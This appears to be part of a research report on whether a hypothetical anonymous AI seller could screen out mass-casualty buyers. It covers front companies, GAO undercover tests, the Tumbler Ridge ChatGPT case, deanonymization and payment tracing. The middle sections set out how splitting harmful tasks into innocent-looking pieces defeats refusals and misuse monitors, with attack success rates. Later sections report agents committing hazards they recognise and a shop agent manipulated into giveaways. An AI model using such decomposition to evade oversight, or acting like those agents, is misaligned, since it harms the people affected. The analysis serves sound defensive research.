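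Some of the best-known weapons programmes bought parts through intermediaries. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran a network that supplied uranium-enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A Malaysian engineering company made precision parts for a member of the network in Dubai, and in October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying the parts to Libya. The manufacturer said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. If so, it knew its immediate customer and the exact shape of every part, but not that the parts were for Libya.

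Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. Followers had bought chemicals and equipment through companies the group controlled, so to a supplier the orders appeared to come from businesses with good reason to deal in chemicals. Aldawsari's supplier had been suspicious partly because he was a private individual using a shipping service as his address, a warning sign that buying through a company removed.

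Iraq went further in 1987 and acquired a supplier, the British machine-tool maker Matrix Churchill, which exported tools that could help make munitions. Prosecutors later accused three of its executives of misleading the government about what the tools were for. The trial collapsed in 1992 after evidence emerged that officials had known of a likely military use. Better customer checks would not have solved this problem, because the customer controlled the company and the officials who could have stopped the exports already had reason to suspect the end use.

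These cases overrepresent buyers who succeeded for a time and were then exposed, so it is unclear from them how many front companies gave up after a supplier asked an awkward question. They do show that a weapons programme can provide a name and an address when a supplier demands them, though that demand is a more serious obstacle for a lone student.

Not knowing a customer's identity would hinder an anonymous AI seller less if the customer were a front company than if it were an individual like Aldawsari. A real company name could even mislead a lawful supplier by making a strange order look innocent. An anonymous seller would not be reassured by a name, but like the lawful supplier, it would not know the end user.

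### Undercover tests of suppliers

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public programmes for Congress, has tested these controls by posing as a buyer. In *Military and Dual-Use Technology* (2009), its investigators used a front company and invented identities to try to buy military items and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) and *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) tested controls on radioactive materials, which an attacker could combine with conventional explosives in a "dirty bomb". The 2016 work followed a 2007 test.

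| Year | What GAO tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Whether fictitious companies could get a licence and buy radioactive devices | They obtained a licence and agreements to buy |
| 2009 | Whether a front company could buy sensitive items inside the US | It bought 12 types and sent dummy versions of some abroad undetected |
| 2016 | Whether three fictitious companies could get a licence for radioactive material | Regulators turned down two and licensed one |
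| 2022 | Whether vendors would sell radioactive material to shell companies with fraudulent licences | Two vendors sold, and a third order failed |

The sellers in the 2009 test had generally broken no rules. GAO found few restrictions on selling such items within the United States, even though some had uses in guided missiles or nuclear weapons. Seven of the 12 types had already appeared in criminal cases about illegal exports, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Finds Gap in U.S. Export Controls*. Suppliers could therefore have learned that the products attracted illicit buyers, but they could not have identified GAO's company as one from that alone.

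In the 2016 test, officials stopped two applications because of what they noticed when they visited the premises, a check that an AI seller cannot make. GAO had rented empty space and had not tried to make it look like a working business. The two refusals show that a visit can expose a thinly disguised company, but they are weaker evidence that it would expose a front with staff and real customers.

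The third order in 2022 failed because someone identified the licence as fraudulent, according to *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian radioactive materials in the United States. Vendors accepted the other two orders, but GAO refused delivery, so the material went back to the vendors.

Sellers of more dangerous quantities than those in the test must first confirm with a regulator or through an official database that the customer is allowed to receive the material. NRC says that about 11,000 transfers a year fall under this requirement, and that GAO agrees the controls on these quantities are effective. Because the regulator or database provides the confirmation, the seller does not have to judge a document that the buyer supplied.

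GAO recommended confirmation with the regulator for the lower category too. The Commission split two to two on a draft rule in March 2024, and GAO still listed its recommendation as open in March 2026. A lawful supplier can still call the regulator voluntarily. No comparable authority would confirm an anonymous buyer's claims to an AI seller, because the buyer gives no name to look up and the seller has no standing to ask.

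The four tests involved too few purchases to estimate how often American suppliers fail. The testers also had legal authority, whereas real attackers risk arrest with every application, and some may never apply for that reason. The tests can show what a supplier misses when somebody tries to deceive it, but not how many would-be attackers are deterred by the prospect of a check.

### What OpenAI noticed before Tumbler Ridge

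Unlike chemical suppliers, AI companies see their customers' conversations. The clearest public example of what a company can learn this way is the ChatGPT account from the Tumbler Ridge case. Its chats described gun violence, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 without telling the police.

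O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's minister for artificial intelligence in a letter that human reviewers had considered whether the user had violated the company's rules and whether it should inform the police. The company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. DW later quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologizing for not alerting the police about the account.

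The table compares OpenAI's response with those of three other sellers.

| Seller | Noticed a warning sign? | Refused further service? | Told the authorities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carolina Biological Supply | Yes, after shipping | Recalled the order | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, banned the account | Not before the attack |
| Philipp K., the pistol dealer | Yes | No | No |
| Jesse Korff, the poison dealer | Yes, the buyer stated her aim | No | No |

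The self-interest argument requires an AI seller to refuse to serve an attacker. Only the pistol and poison dealers failed to refuse. OpenAI did refuse, by banning the account, but an account ban cannot stop a person from using a gun. Refusal protects the seller's interests only when the attacker needs something from the seller that is hard to get elsewhere.

O'Leary wrote in a February 2026 letter that OpenAI would now refer the same account to police. Its criteria had become more flexible to account for users who might pose an imminent threat without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. But O'Leary wrote this after OpenAI had learned how the case ended, and did not say how many harmless users OpenAI would also refer under the new criteria.

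OpenAI also discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. Its system for recognising banned users who return had missed this account, which the company found only after the attacker's name became public. An AI seller that knew its customers only by alias might never receive a name that connected a customer's accounts, and would have to link them in other ways.

### Whether anonymity must make a seller worse

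Anonymous sellers seem bound to do worse than lawful ones, because they lack most of the information that exposed Aldawsari, cannot inspect premises and have no regulator to confirm a licence. Lawful suppliers with these advantages still sold to front companies and undercover investigators.

Lawful and anonymous sellers see different messages, because buyers adjust what they say to the person they are dealing with. The conclusion would hold if everything else were the same, because a seller who saw the same messages plus a verified name would have at least as much to judge from.

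Aldawsari told his lawful supplier a story about cleaning products. Two customers of illegal sellers were more open. The London customer told Korff that she meant to kill her mother, and David S. made a remark to Philipp K. about shooting foreigners. Buyers have to seem law-abiding to a lawful supplier, but they do not need to hide an interest in crime from an illegal seller and may reveal more than they intend.

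An anonymous seller might also be less trusting than a supplier who checks identity. BIS allows exporters to rely on what a customer tells them unless there is a red flag, and a respectable company name makes an order look normal. A seller who expects every buyer to be breaking some law has no reason to extend that trust. But the seller would still have to distinguish attackers from other criminals, such as fraudsters, and might distrust both equally.

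The evidence for greater candour is thin. Three buyers are too few to establish a pattern, and buyers who kept silent are much less likely to have left a record of what they intended. The Tumbler Ridge account also shows that a user may write about violence to a lawful company, not only to an illegal seller. Some people may talk freely to a chatbot because it feels private, and an AI seller could benefit from this too.

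Buyers' candour about their purpose would help an AI seller most with impulsive or inexperienced buyers, who are also the most likely to fail an identity check. It might therefore partly make up for not knowing their names. It would help much less against a state programme that employs professional buyers, or against an intermediary who doesn't know the client's real purpose.

Buyers may also be candid only when the truth won't lose them the sale. Korff's customer could tell him the truth because he was willing to sell to her anyway. If AI sellers became known for refusing such orders, buyers would have the same reason to lie to them that Aldawsari had to lie to Carolina Biological Supply.

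## Orders that show only part of a project

A seller may catch a buyer lying about a purpose, as the FBI caught Aldawsari, but some buyers can avoid lying by placing partial orders. A partial order is a request for one piece of a larger project, and the piece looks harmless or ordinary on its own. The buyer can describe that piece accurately and leave out the rest.

An AI seller could fully understand an order for one part of a project and still not know what it was contributing to. The seller cannot see who will put the parts together, because that happens after delivery.

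### Two worlds with the same orders

Suppose a harmful project needs three pieces, A, B and C. No piece is enough by itself, and ordinary buyers also want each one. In one month an AI seller receives one order for each piece, from three aliases with no visible connection, and delivers all three.

A single buyer may control the three aliases and combine the pieces, or the aliases may belong to three strangers who each wanted one piece and never hear of one another. The wording, timing and payments are the same in both cases, but the project is completed only in the first.

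Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a company offering a language model cannot tell such worlds apart. The proof goes order by order, with the seller's rule for accepting orders held fixed, including any coin tosses it uses. The first order is the same in both worlds, so the seller gives the same response. The second order and the history before it are then also the same, so the second response is the same, and so on to the last order. A seller that refuses every order prevents the project but still cannot tell whether there was one.

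The three orders are equally likely in both worlds, so their likelihood ratio is 1. By Bayes' rule, they don't change the seller's odds, even if one world was already more probable.

Sun and colleagues show that summaries, risk scores, comparisons between orders and even retraining the model on the orders add no information about the buyer's purpose, because the same orders give the same results whether the project is harmless or meant to cause mass casualties. A follow-up question does bring in new information, but a buyer with an innocent explanation for one part of the project can give it in either case.

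The argument also assumes, in the seller's favor, that all three orders go to the same seller. If they went to three different sellers, each would know about only one piece.

### The price of stopping a project

A seller that doesn't know who is behind the project can still stop it by refusing everyone who wants one of the pieces. This also turns away ordinary buyers, and Sun and colleagues worked out how many.

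Call an ordinary order a lookalike if it asks for the same piece as an order from a harmful project. Withholding one piece is enough to stop a project, so the seller should choose the piece with the fewest lookalikes. D is the sum of these smallest numbers over all the projects the seller wants to stop. B is the number of ordinary orders it is willing to refuse, on average (the letter has nothing to do with piece B). However well the seller chooses, it cannot push the success rate of the likeliest project below

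1 − B/D,

or below zero if B is larger than D. The next table gives an invented example with two projects.

| Project | Lookalikes for each needed piece | Smallest number |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15, 60 and 200 | 15 |
| Second | 25 and 90 | 25 |
| Total (D) | | 40 |

If the seller will refuse 10 ordinary orders, the success rate is 1 − 10/40, or 75%.

The seller can't distinguish the dangerous order in the first project from 15 ordinary ones. To refuse it a quarter of the time, the seller also has to refuse those ordinary orders a quarter of the time, or 3.75 of them on average. The same protection against the second project means refusing an average of 6.25 ordinary orders, which brings the total to the 10 that the seller can refuse.

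The seller does best to make one random decision for both projects. A quarter of the time, it refuses all orders for both chosen pieces, and otherwise it refuses none of them. If it decided separately for each project, each would still have a 75% chance of succeeding, but the chance that at least one succeeds would rise from 75% to about 94%.

A seller trying to lower the average success rate could instead use all 10 refusals on the first project. That project would then succeed a third of the time and the second would succeed every time, for an average of 67%.

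Companies that sell access to language models want to keep B small because false refusals annoy customers. An AI seller with a lot to lose might accept a much larger B. With the earlier example's $1,000 profit and $10 million loss, a seller that knew both projects were under way could refuse all 40 lookalikes for only $40,000 in lost profit. To stop a single project, it could refuse up to about 10,000 lookalikes before the lost profit exceeded the loss it avoided.

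But a seller would rarely know that a dangerous project existed. If the chance that any of the orders belonged to one were only one in a thousand, the limit would fall from 10,000 lookalikes to 10. The seller would also have to know in advance which pieces such a project needs. Sun and colleagues assume that their ideal defender has a fixed list of projects and knows exactly which requests contribute to each.

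### What the formula assumes

The formula depends on several assumptions, and some of them favour the seller when they fail.

| Assumption | What changes if it fails |
|---|---|
| The buyer gets one attempt at each piece | Success rises with further attempts |
| The seller has no linkage, meaning evidence that two accounts, orders or payments belong to the same buyer or project | The seller can recognise pieces that belong together |
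| As far as the seller can tell, the dangerous order is equally likely to be any of the orders for that piece | The seller can refuse the more suspicious ones first |
| No order serves two projects | One refusal may stop both, so the seller does better |
| The buyer has no other way to complete the project | Withholding a piece may achieve nothing |

The third assumption fails if ordinary buyers are regular customers and the dangerous buyer is new. Sun and colleagues used the lookalikes from their test to calculate how many an ideal defender would have to refuse in order to stop every project. The defender would have to refuse about 0.8% of the lookalikes if ordinary users came from recognisable groups, and 17.54% if everyone arrived under a new identity. An anonymous market would probably fall between these figures, since some accounts have a long history and many do not.

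This advantage does not last if buyers can try again. When the seller can refuse no more than 1% of lookalikes, an attacker's success rate in the favourable case rises from zero to 37% after two attempts and 92% after sixteen. Buyers also learn from refusals what the seller accepts, but the seller never learns whether it refused an attacker or an ordinary customer.

Reliably linking orders to the same buyer would change the result. Sun and colleagues included an imaginary defender that could see who combined the answers. It stopped every project without refusing any ordinary requests, because it could wait to refuse a buyer until they were about to get the last missing piece.

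Making new identities expensive would help too, for example through deposits or a reputation that takes months to build, though less against well-funded buyers.

A seller could also control how buyers use its work. If the seller ran a hacking tool itself and handed over only the agreed result, it would see the target, and the buyer could not reuse the tool in another project. This would work for some services, but not for written advice, which the buyer can use anywhere.

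### A test with 11,393 lookalikes

Sun and colleagues tested their theory on invented programming tasks related to hacking, which they ran only in an isolated environment. Commercial models refused every task when given it whole. The main collection contains 91 tasks, divided into 365 pieces. Each piece has at least ten lookalikes, and there are 11,393 lookalikes in total. Automatic tests confirmed that the answer to each lookalike did the same job as the piece it matched.

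For these 91 tasks, D is 1,998. Even a defender that recognised every piece would therefore have to refuse 1,998 of the 11,393 lookalikes, or 17.54%, to stop all the tasks. If it could refuse only 1% of lookalikes, the formula gives attackers a success rate of about 94%.

The researchers then compared practical defences on tasks they had set aside for evaluation. They allowed each defence to refuse at most 1% of lookalikes and 0.5% of unrelated requests.

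| Defence | Attack success, one attempt | Lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Best practical defence within both limits | 97.64% | 0.64% |
| Perfect recognition of pieces, one record for all users | 0% | 22.34% |
| Perfect recognition of pieces, separate record for each identity | 100% | 0% |
| Imaginary defender that sees who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

As the two middle rows show, a defence that keeps a single record for all users treats strangers as one buyer and refuses many of them, while one that keeps separate records misses a buyer who uses several aliases. On kinds of task that were new to them, the defences within the limits let through at least 99% of attacks after one attempt and 100% after two.

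Five of the eight practical defences reliably distinguished a relevant piece of a project from an unrelated request, scoring about 0.97 or higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But all eight were close to guessing when distinguishing an attacker's request from a lookalike, with scores between 0.49 and 0.54.

Several defences had at first seemed almost perfect at this second task. But the process for writing lookalikes had put the same introductory text into every one, and the defences were detecting that text. Their advantage disappeared once the researchers deleted it. Other impressive results on divided tasks could have a similar cause.

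The lookalikes in the test are artificial, and the researchers rotated which request counted as the attacker's so that wording could not give it away. The results therefore apply to a seller with many customers who want the same pieces, but they don't show how common such customers are. The comparison of hacking, synthesis and planning orders suggested that their number varies greatly between services.

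### Monitors that can connect requests

Other benchmarks are more encouraging, mostly because they let the monitor connect some of the requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on dangerous questions that a model had broken up into harmless-looking ones. A standard safety classifier that read one request at a time scored 0.60 on the same scale, barely better than guessing. Training it on questions broken up in this way raised its score to 0.76.

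A larger model improved from 0.71 to 0.86 when it could review a user's most suspicious past requests together. Such a review requires the company to trace all the requests to one user, which an anonymous seller often could not do.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) described a later monitor that grouped similar activity from different accounts and used a language model to review the suspicious groups. They compared it with a monitor that read each conversation separately.

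| Ordinary conversations per attack conversation | Attacks caught by grouping | Attacks caught separately | Ordinary conversations wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% to 87% | 75% | 2% to 3% |
| 100 | 66% | 55% | 1.5% |

Grouping helped in both settings, but it caught fewer attacks when they were rarer. An AI seller would face a harder problem still, because in the earlier example only one order in 20,000 came from a mass-casualty customer. Such orders are about 200 times rarer than attacks were in the harder of these two tests.

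Sun and colleagues adapted the grouping monitor for their main test, where it missed every attack, probably because the ordinary traffic was different. Brown's team used general coding and web tasks as ordinary traffic, so the pieces of one attack resembled one another more than they resembled the other requests. In Sun's test, ordinary users asked for the same pieces as the attacker. Sun's team also used a small judging model and allowed fewer false refusals, which somewhat disadvantages the monitor in the comparison.

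An AI seller that received a cluster of unusual orders might therefore notice something suspicious, but one that sold a popular hacking tool would be much less likely to.

*TwinGate* (2026) described a defence for traffic that a company cannot trace to particular users. The defence searches all incoming requests for signs of a shared intent, and it outperformed three alternatives in the paper's own evaluation. Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao worked on both this system and the later study of unlinkable identities, which tested it again. In that later test, settings that refused at most 1% of lookalikes blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated requests, so no usable setting stopped the attacks.

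Even a monitor that can follow a whole exchange may raise the alarm at the wrong time. For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi built about 6,200 transcripts and tested 17 versions of a monitor. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, most versions caught between 78% and 96% of the divided tasks. But the first alarm came between the first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only 14% to 50% of cases, and most of the mistimed alarms were too early.

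An early alarm would be less of a problem for an AI seller than for a company that wants to avoid interrupting legitimate work, because refusing a dangerous project too soon still prevents the harm. The false alarms matter more, because their 10% rate is ten times that of the check in the earlier example. The transcripts are also artificial, since a single language model wrote the agents' messages and simulated most of the tools' responses.

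### What the AI doing the work notices

An AI seller would do the work itself, so it is closer to the agent in these experiments than to a monitor. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven agents on 253 harmful office and computing tasks, such as stealing data or altering audit records. The agents received each task once as a whole and once in pieces, with no memory of the conversation about earlier pieces.

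Six of the agents refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks. When the same tasks were split into pieces, these agents refused any part of only 6% to 17% of them and fully completed 43% to 68%. The seventh agent's refusals fell from 24% to 2%.

These agents had been willing to refuse, as an AI seller would be under the self-interest argument. They were reluctant because of safety training rather than fear for their own survival, but with either motive, an agent has to recognise the task to refuse it. Three separate safety models, which saw one piece at a time, classified about 97% of the pieces as harmless.

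In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-linked group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage against about thirty targets worldwide. According to the summary by Brown and colleagues, the group gave the agent small tasks that looked innocent, without telling it what they were for, and Anthropic later recognised the misuse by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

Each session showed only part of the campaign, but the company could see activity across many sessions. An AI seller that kept good records might connect orders in a similar way, but it would have less information about buyers on an anonymous market. The campaign aimed to steal information, not to kill people, so it is evidence about divided work rather than about mass-casualty customers.

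Even an AI seller that pieces together all the facts may not act on them. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on everyday hazards, such as allergies and drug interactions, that they can recognise only by combining two harmless facts. According to its subtitle, the agents know about the harm and commit it anyway. Nobody tries to deceive the agents in these tests, so the results are only indirect evidence of how sellers would handle dangerous buyers.

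### When a piece gives the project away

The two-worlds argument is weakest for parts of a project that few other customers want. If a part has no ordinary buyers at all, the seller can refuse every order for it without losing legitimate business. Unusual biological or chemical requests come closest to this, while intrusion tools have many ordinary buyers.

A combination of orders is also more informative when ordinary buyers rarely order the pieces. Suppose that each month there is a 10% chance of an ordinary order for A, and independent 10% chances of ordinary orders for B and C. All three would arrive together by coincidence in about one month in 1,000. If a real project brings all three in one month in 10,000, there is about a 9% chance that a set of all three comes from a project. The seller still cannot tell whether it does, but has good reason to take that possibility seriously. If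 ordinary buyers order all three pieces every month, the combination is almost no evidence of a project.

Long engagements also help the seller. In Brown and colleagues' tests, a standard monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate caught essentially all attacks within one conversation. When testers spent two months trying to defeat the grouping monitor, it caught all 29 attempts to spread a task over successive messages in a single conversation. Detection improved over the first few thousand words and then levelled off.

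A buyer who needs explanations, revisions or help when something fails would tend to reveal more about the project than one who buys a finished product. This makes it harder to hide a project by splitting it into partial orders when the work involves planning, because each new task depends on what the earlier ones achieved. A state programme with its own specialists could avoid most of these conversations with sellers.

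The buyer also has to make the pieces work together. Sun and colleagues had an AI model play the buyer, and it could assemble only 262 of the 491 tasks they screened, even with no defences in place. About 86% of the pieces worked, but one bad piece could make a whole task fail. Kothamasu and colleagues likewise found that most failures on divided tasks happened because agents could not do the work, rather than because they refused.

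These were computer tasks, where a program can immediately check whether a piece works. A buyer assembling a physical weapon would usually lack such a test and might need practical experience that a seller can't send as a file. But the model used in the 262 successes could not complete those tasks alone, so buyers can use their own software to make up for some missing skill.

A buyer who still could not assemble the project might hire a seller to do it. That seller would see A, B and C together, so it could recognise the project much more easily than the sellers who supplied the pieces.

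## What an AI seller could find out that a human seller could not

Partial orders hide a project only while the seller has not linked them, and an AI seller could look for links on a scale that few human sellers could manage. It could search the web for every alias, follow every payment, question every buyer at length and compare its records with those of its copies.

A human investigator could do most of this too. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) notes that language models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly lower the cost. The paper's agent spent $1 to $4 on each person it tried to identify. That is at most 0.4% of a $1,000 profit on an order, so an AI seller could investigate every buyer.

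### Linking accounts by what people write

The seller compares a buyer's messages with messages from other accounts or with public web pages. The output is a proposed match, either another alias or a real name, usually with a confidence score. Researchers judge these systems by recall, the share of true matches they find, and precision, the share of proposed matches that are right.

Lermen and colleagues built a system that summarises what each account reveals about its owner, searches for similar summaries and has a language model choose the best candidate or return no match. The table shows the system's recall when they set the threshold so that 99% of its matches were right.

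| Task | Candidate accounts | Recall | Recall of an older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to an account on Hacker News, a technology forum | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in one film forum to their posts in others | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match a Reddit user's older comments to newer ones, with a year's gap | 10,000 | About a third | Close to 0% |

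The last task is the closest to recognising a returning buyer under a new alias, but the system could draw on hundreds of comments per person. With less material, it found a smaller share of users. In the film test, at 90% precision, it found 3.1% of those who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that recall would probably be lower for people who are trying to hide. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their LinkedIn pages, so they may not have cared about anonymity. Two halves of one Reddit account also resemble each other more than two accounts that somebody wants to keep separate.

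Most of an AI seller's customers would also have no matching account for it to find. Let π be the share of accounts that have a match, r the share of those that the system matches correctly, w the share of those that it matches to the wrong person, and f the share of accounts without a match that it matches to someone anyway. Then

precision = πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)f).

Lermen and colleagues calculate that a version of their system would still find 9% of matches at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That would require f, the rate of false matches among accounts without a match, to be no higher than about one in a million. But they tested only 5,000 such accounts, which is far too few to establish a rate that low. The result depends on none of those accounts producing a false match, because a single one would have cut the precision to about 4%. The researchers do warn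 that the measure varies a lot when matches are this rare.

A seller would usually have a conversation rather than years of posts. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether models could identify people from 822 invented interviews, each based on a real person with a public web page and containing about 800 words of answers. The five strongest of 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. The models' confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether they were right. For six set-ups, 18% to 45% of all the names they gave were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names they gave with high confidence.

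Real interviews were much harder to trace to a person. Wen and Li searched for the people behind 1,250 anonymised interviews that Anthropic had published, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number of identifiable interviewees may be higher, because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of names to check against. The invented interviews described people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, which most interviewees, and presumably most buyers of criminal services, have not done.

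An AI seller can sometimes identify a customer from small clues if it has other records to compare them with. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a few slightly altered film ratings and asked which of 1,000 anonymous Netflix users they came from. With two ratings, the better agent was right 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for a method specialists had designed for the task. The researchers also gave an agent 40 old AOL search histories, and it named the person behind ten of them. They had chosen histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, so the 25% success rate would not apply to an average customer.

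Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison for a seller's own records. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, they ask whether an AI company could recognise anonymous customers from their requests alone. Their data included general chats and programming sessions, with median lengths of 45 and 58 words respectively. They set the system to wrongly recognise at most 10% of people it had never seen. It linked at least one conversation to the right person for up to 10% of the general users and for 50% to 75% of the programmers, of whom there were only about 30.

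Suppose that 1,000 new aliases contact an AI seller, that 50 of them belong to earlier buyers, and that the seller wrongly links about 95 of the other 950 to earlier buyers. If it recognised 10% of the returning buyers, it would find 5 of them, and 5% of its links would be right. If it recognised 60%, it would find 30, and 24% of its links would be right. It could use such links as a reason to look more closely at a buyer, but not as proof that two aliases belong to the same person.

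Researchers have also applied these methods to darknet markets. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) describes *VendorLink*, a system that compares advertisements to find vendors who use different aliases or move between markets. Vendors have to advertise publicly to attract customers, whereas buyers write mostly in private, so a seller would have less writing to analyze from a buyer than the buyer would have from the seller.

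Buyers can respond by having an AI write their messages. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when three language models rewrote personal stories, the authors' styles became more alike. But Pham and colleagues found that two rewriting tools made almost no difference to their results. Their system compared the subject of each conversation as well as its style, and a buyer still has to ask for what they want even if an AI rewrites the order.

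### Tracing payments

When a buyer pays in Bitcoin, the seller can see the payment on a public ledger, along with the earlier payments that funded it. The ledger lists addresses instead of names, so tracing the buyer takes two steps. Clustering groups the addresses that probably have one owner, and attribution identifies that owner.

The most common clustering rule, the multi-input heuristic, assumes that if several addresses jointly fund one payment, they belong to the same person or organisation. The rule fails when several people combine their money in one payment. *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) reports that police forces use the rule widely but researchers have rarely checked it against reliable records.

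Attribution has done well in at least one test. *Ghost Clusters*, by Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, compared the attributions of Chainalysis, the leading tracing company, with records from three illicit services that the authorities had seized. Two were darknet markets, and the third, BestMixer, pooled customers' cryptocurrency to obscure where it came from. Chainalysis said it had a true positive rate of up to 94.85%, with minimal false positives, according to Moen's *Chainalysis Blockchain Data Proven Highly Accurate by Independent Study* (2025).

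This is the company's summary of its best result, and it concerns services that handled many payments. A buyer who pays once leaves much less to analyse. Attribution also tends to stop at the service, so the seller might learn that the money came from a certain darknet market but not which user sent it. If the trail leads to a cryptocurrency exchange that checks identity documents, the police can demand the customer's name, but an anonymous seller cannot.

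Criminals have already bought tracing services to check their own money. Krebs on Security (2021) reported on Antinalysis, a service that told users how "clean" their Bitcoin addresses would look to police and exchanges. Tom Robinson, co-founder of the tracing company Elliptic, said it helped money launderers test whether exchanges would recognise their funds as the proceeds of crime. An AI seller could use a similar service to check a buyer's money.

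An AI seller might not keep its access to commercial anti-money-laundering data for long. Antinalysis depended on AMLBot, a company that sells such data, and Forkast reports that AMLBot suspended it within eight hours of a blog post by Elliptic. An AI seller could cluster addresses without anyone's help, because the ledger is public, but it would still need a source of names.

Some cryptocurrencies are much harder to trace. Monero, for example, hides the real source of each payment among decoys. According to *ART* (2025), a study of illicit activity in Monero, the tracing methods that worked on early versions no longer apply, and newer ones have limited success, work only under strict conditions and take considerable computing power. A seller could insist on Bitcoin, but a buyer's preference for Monero is weak evidence of their purpose, because ordinary criminals have the same reasons to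 prefer it as mass-casualty customers do.

Regular habits can undo some of this protection. *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (2026), which examines the privacy tool Railgun, cites earlier research on Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private payments. Zcash's founders and its miners, who earn new coins by running the network, withdrew money in recognisable periodic patterns, which made their transactions less anonymous. Buyers can avoid leaving such a pattern by paying through others.

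### From a name to an end use

Account linking and payment tracing help mainly with one of the four meanings of "identify", which is finding out who the buyer is. A seller that traced an alias to a named laboratory technician would still not know what the technician would use the purchase for.

A buyer's name can change the odds if it leads to other evidence. Suppose the seller can name 30% of its buyers, and among those it finds public statements supporting violence from 20% of mass-casualty customers and 0.1% of the others. In the earlier example of 100,000 orders, it would flag about 30 ordinary buyers and, on average, 0.3 of the 5 mass-casualty customers.

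About 1% of the flagged buyers would be mass-casualty customers, which is enough to justify refusing them at a loss of $10 million. But the seller would still serve 4.7 of the 5 mass-casualty customers. Even if it knew every buyer's name, it would serve 4, because most of these customers have said nothing in public that reveals their intent.

### Questioning the buyer

The most direct way to learn the end use is to ask the buyer questions and judge from the answers whether their story is true. An AI seller could ask every buyer the same questions, remember all the answers, check them against public sources and return to a point weeks later, which a human seller with hundreds of customers would not have time to do.

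An AI seller's ability to recognise a lie is less certain than its ability to link two accounts. None of the linking experiments asked a model to tell a lying buyer from an honest one. In one of them, though, Wen and Li replaced identifying facts in their interviews with plausible false ones, and the models' average accuracy fell by half. Several models noticed contradictions but dismissed them as transcription errors. This helped them name the right person, but a seller that did the same would miss a buyer's lies.

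A good lie detector would not be enough either, because ordinary criminals lie too. Suppose the detector catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of honest buyers, and that 90% of mass-casualty customers lie. If no ordinary buyers lied, the detector would flag 73% of mass-casualty customers and 10% of ordinary buyers, a likelihood ratio of 7.3. If 30% of ordinary buyers lied, perhaps about where they live or how much they can pay, the detector would flag 31% of all ordinary buyers, and the ratio would fall to about 2.4.

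With that ratio, a flagged order has a 0.012% chance of coming from a mass-casualty customer, just above the refusal threshold of 0.01%. The seller would turn away almost a third of its ordinary customers for a small expected gain. To do better, it would have to find out what a buyer was lying about, but an intermediary who doesn't know the end use would not be lying.

Buyers can also prepare a cover story before they make contact, and experiments with AI agents as traders suggest that some agents would believe it. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Most of the customers were Anthropic staff, and many of them tried to trick it.

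Claudius lost money in the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Staff talked it into many discounts, and it gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also turned down $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, it announced a plan to drop discount codes but was offering them again within days.

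But Anthropic also reports that Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. So it was much stricter about its products than about checking customers' claims, rather like the darknet markets that banned certain goods but did not question buyers.

In the second phase, the shop used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and better tools and instructions. It expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the new agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them, and it tripled the number of refunds.

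Claudius still believed things without evidence. While the shop was choosing a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by their colleague Mihir. Claudius accepted the claim and later announced that Mihir himself had become chief executive. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that US law forbids such contracts.

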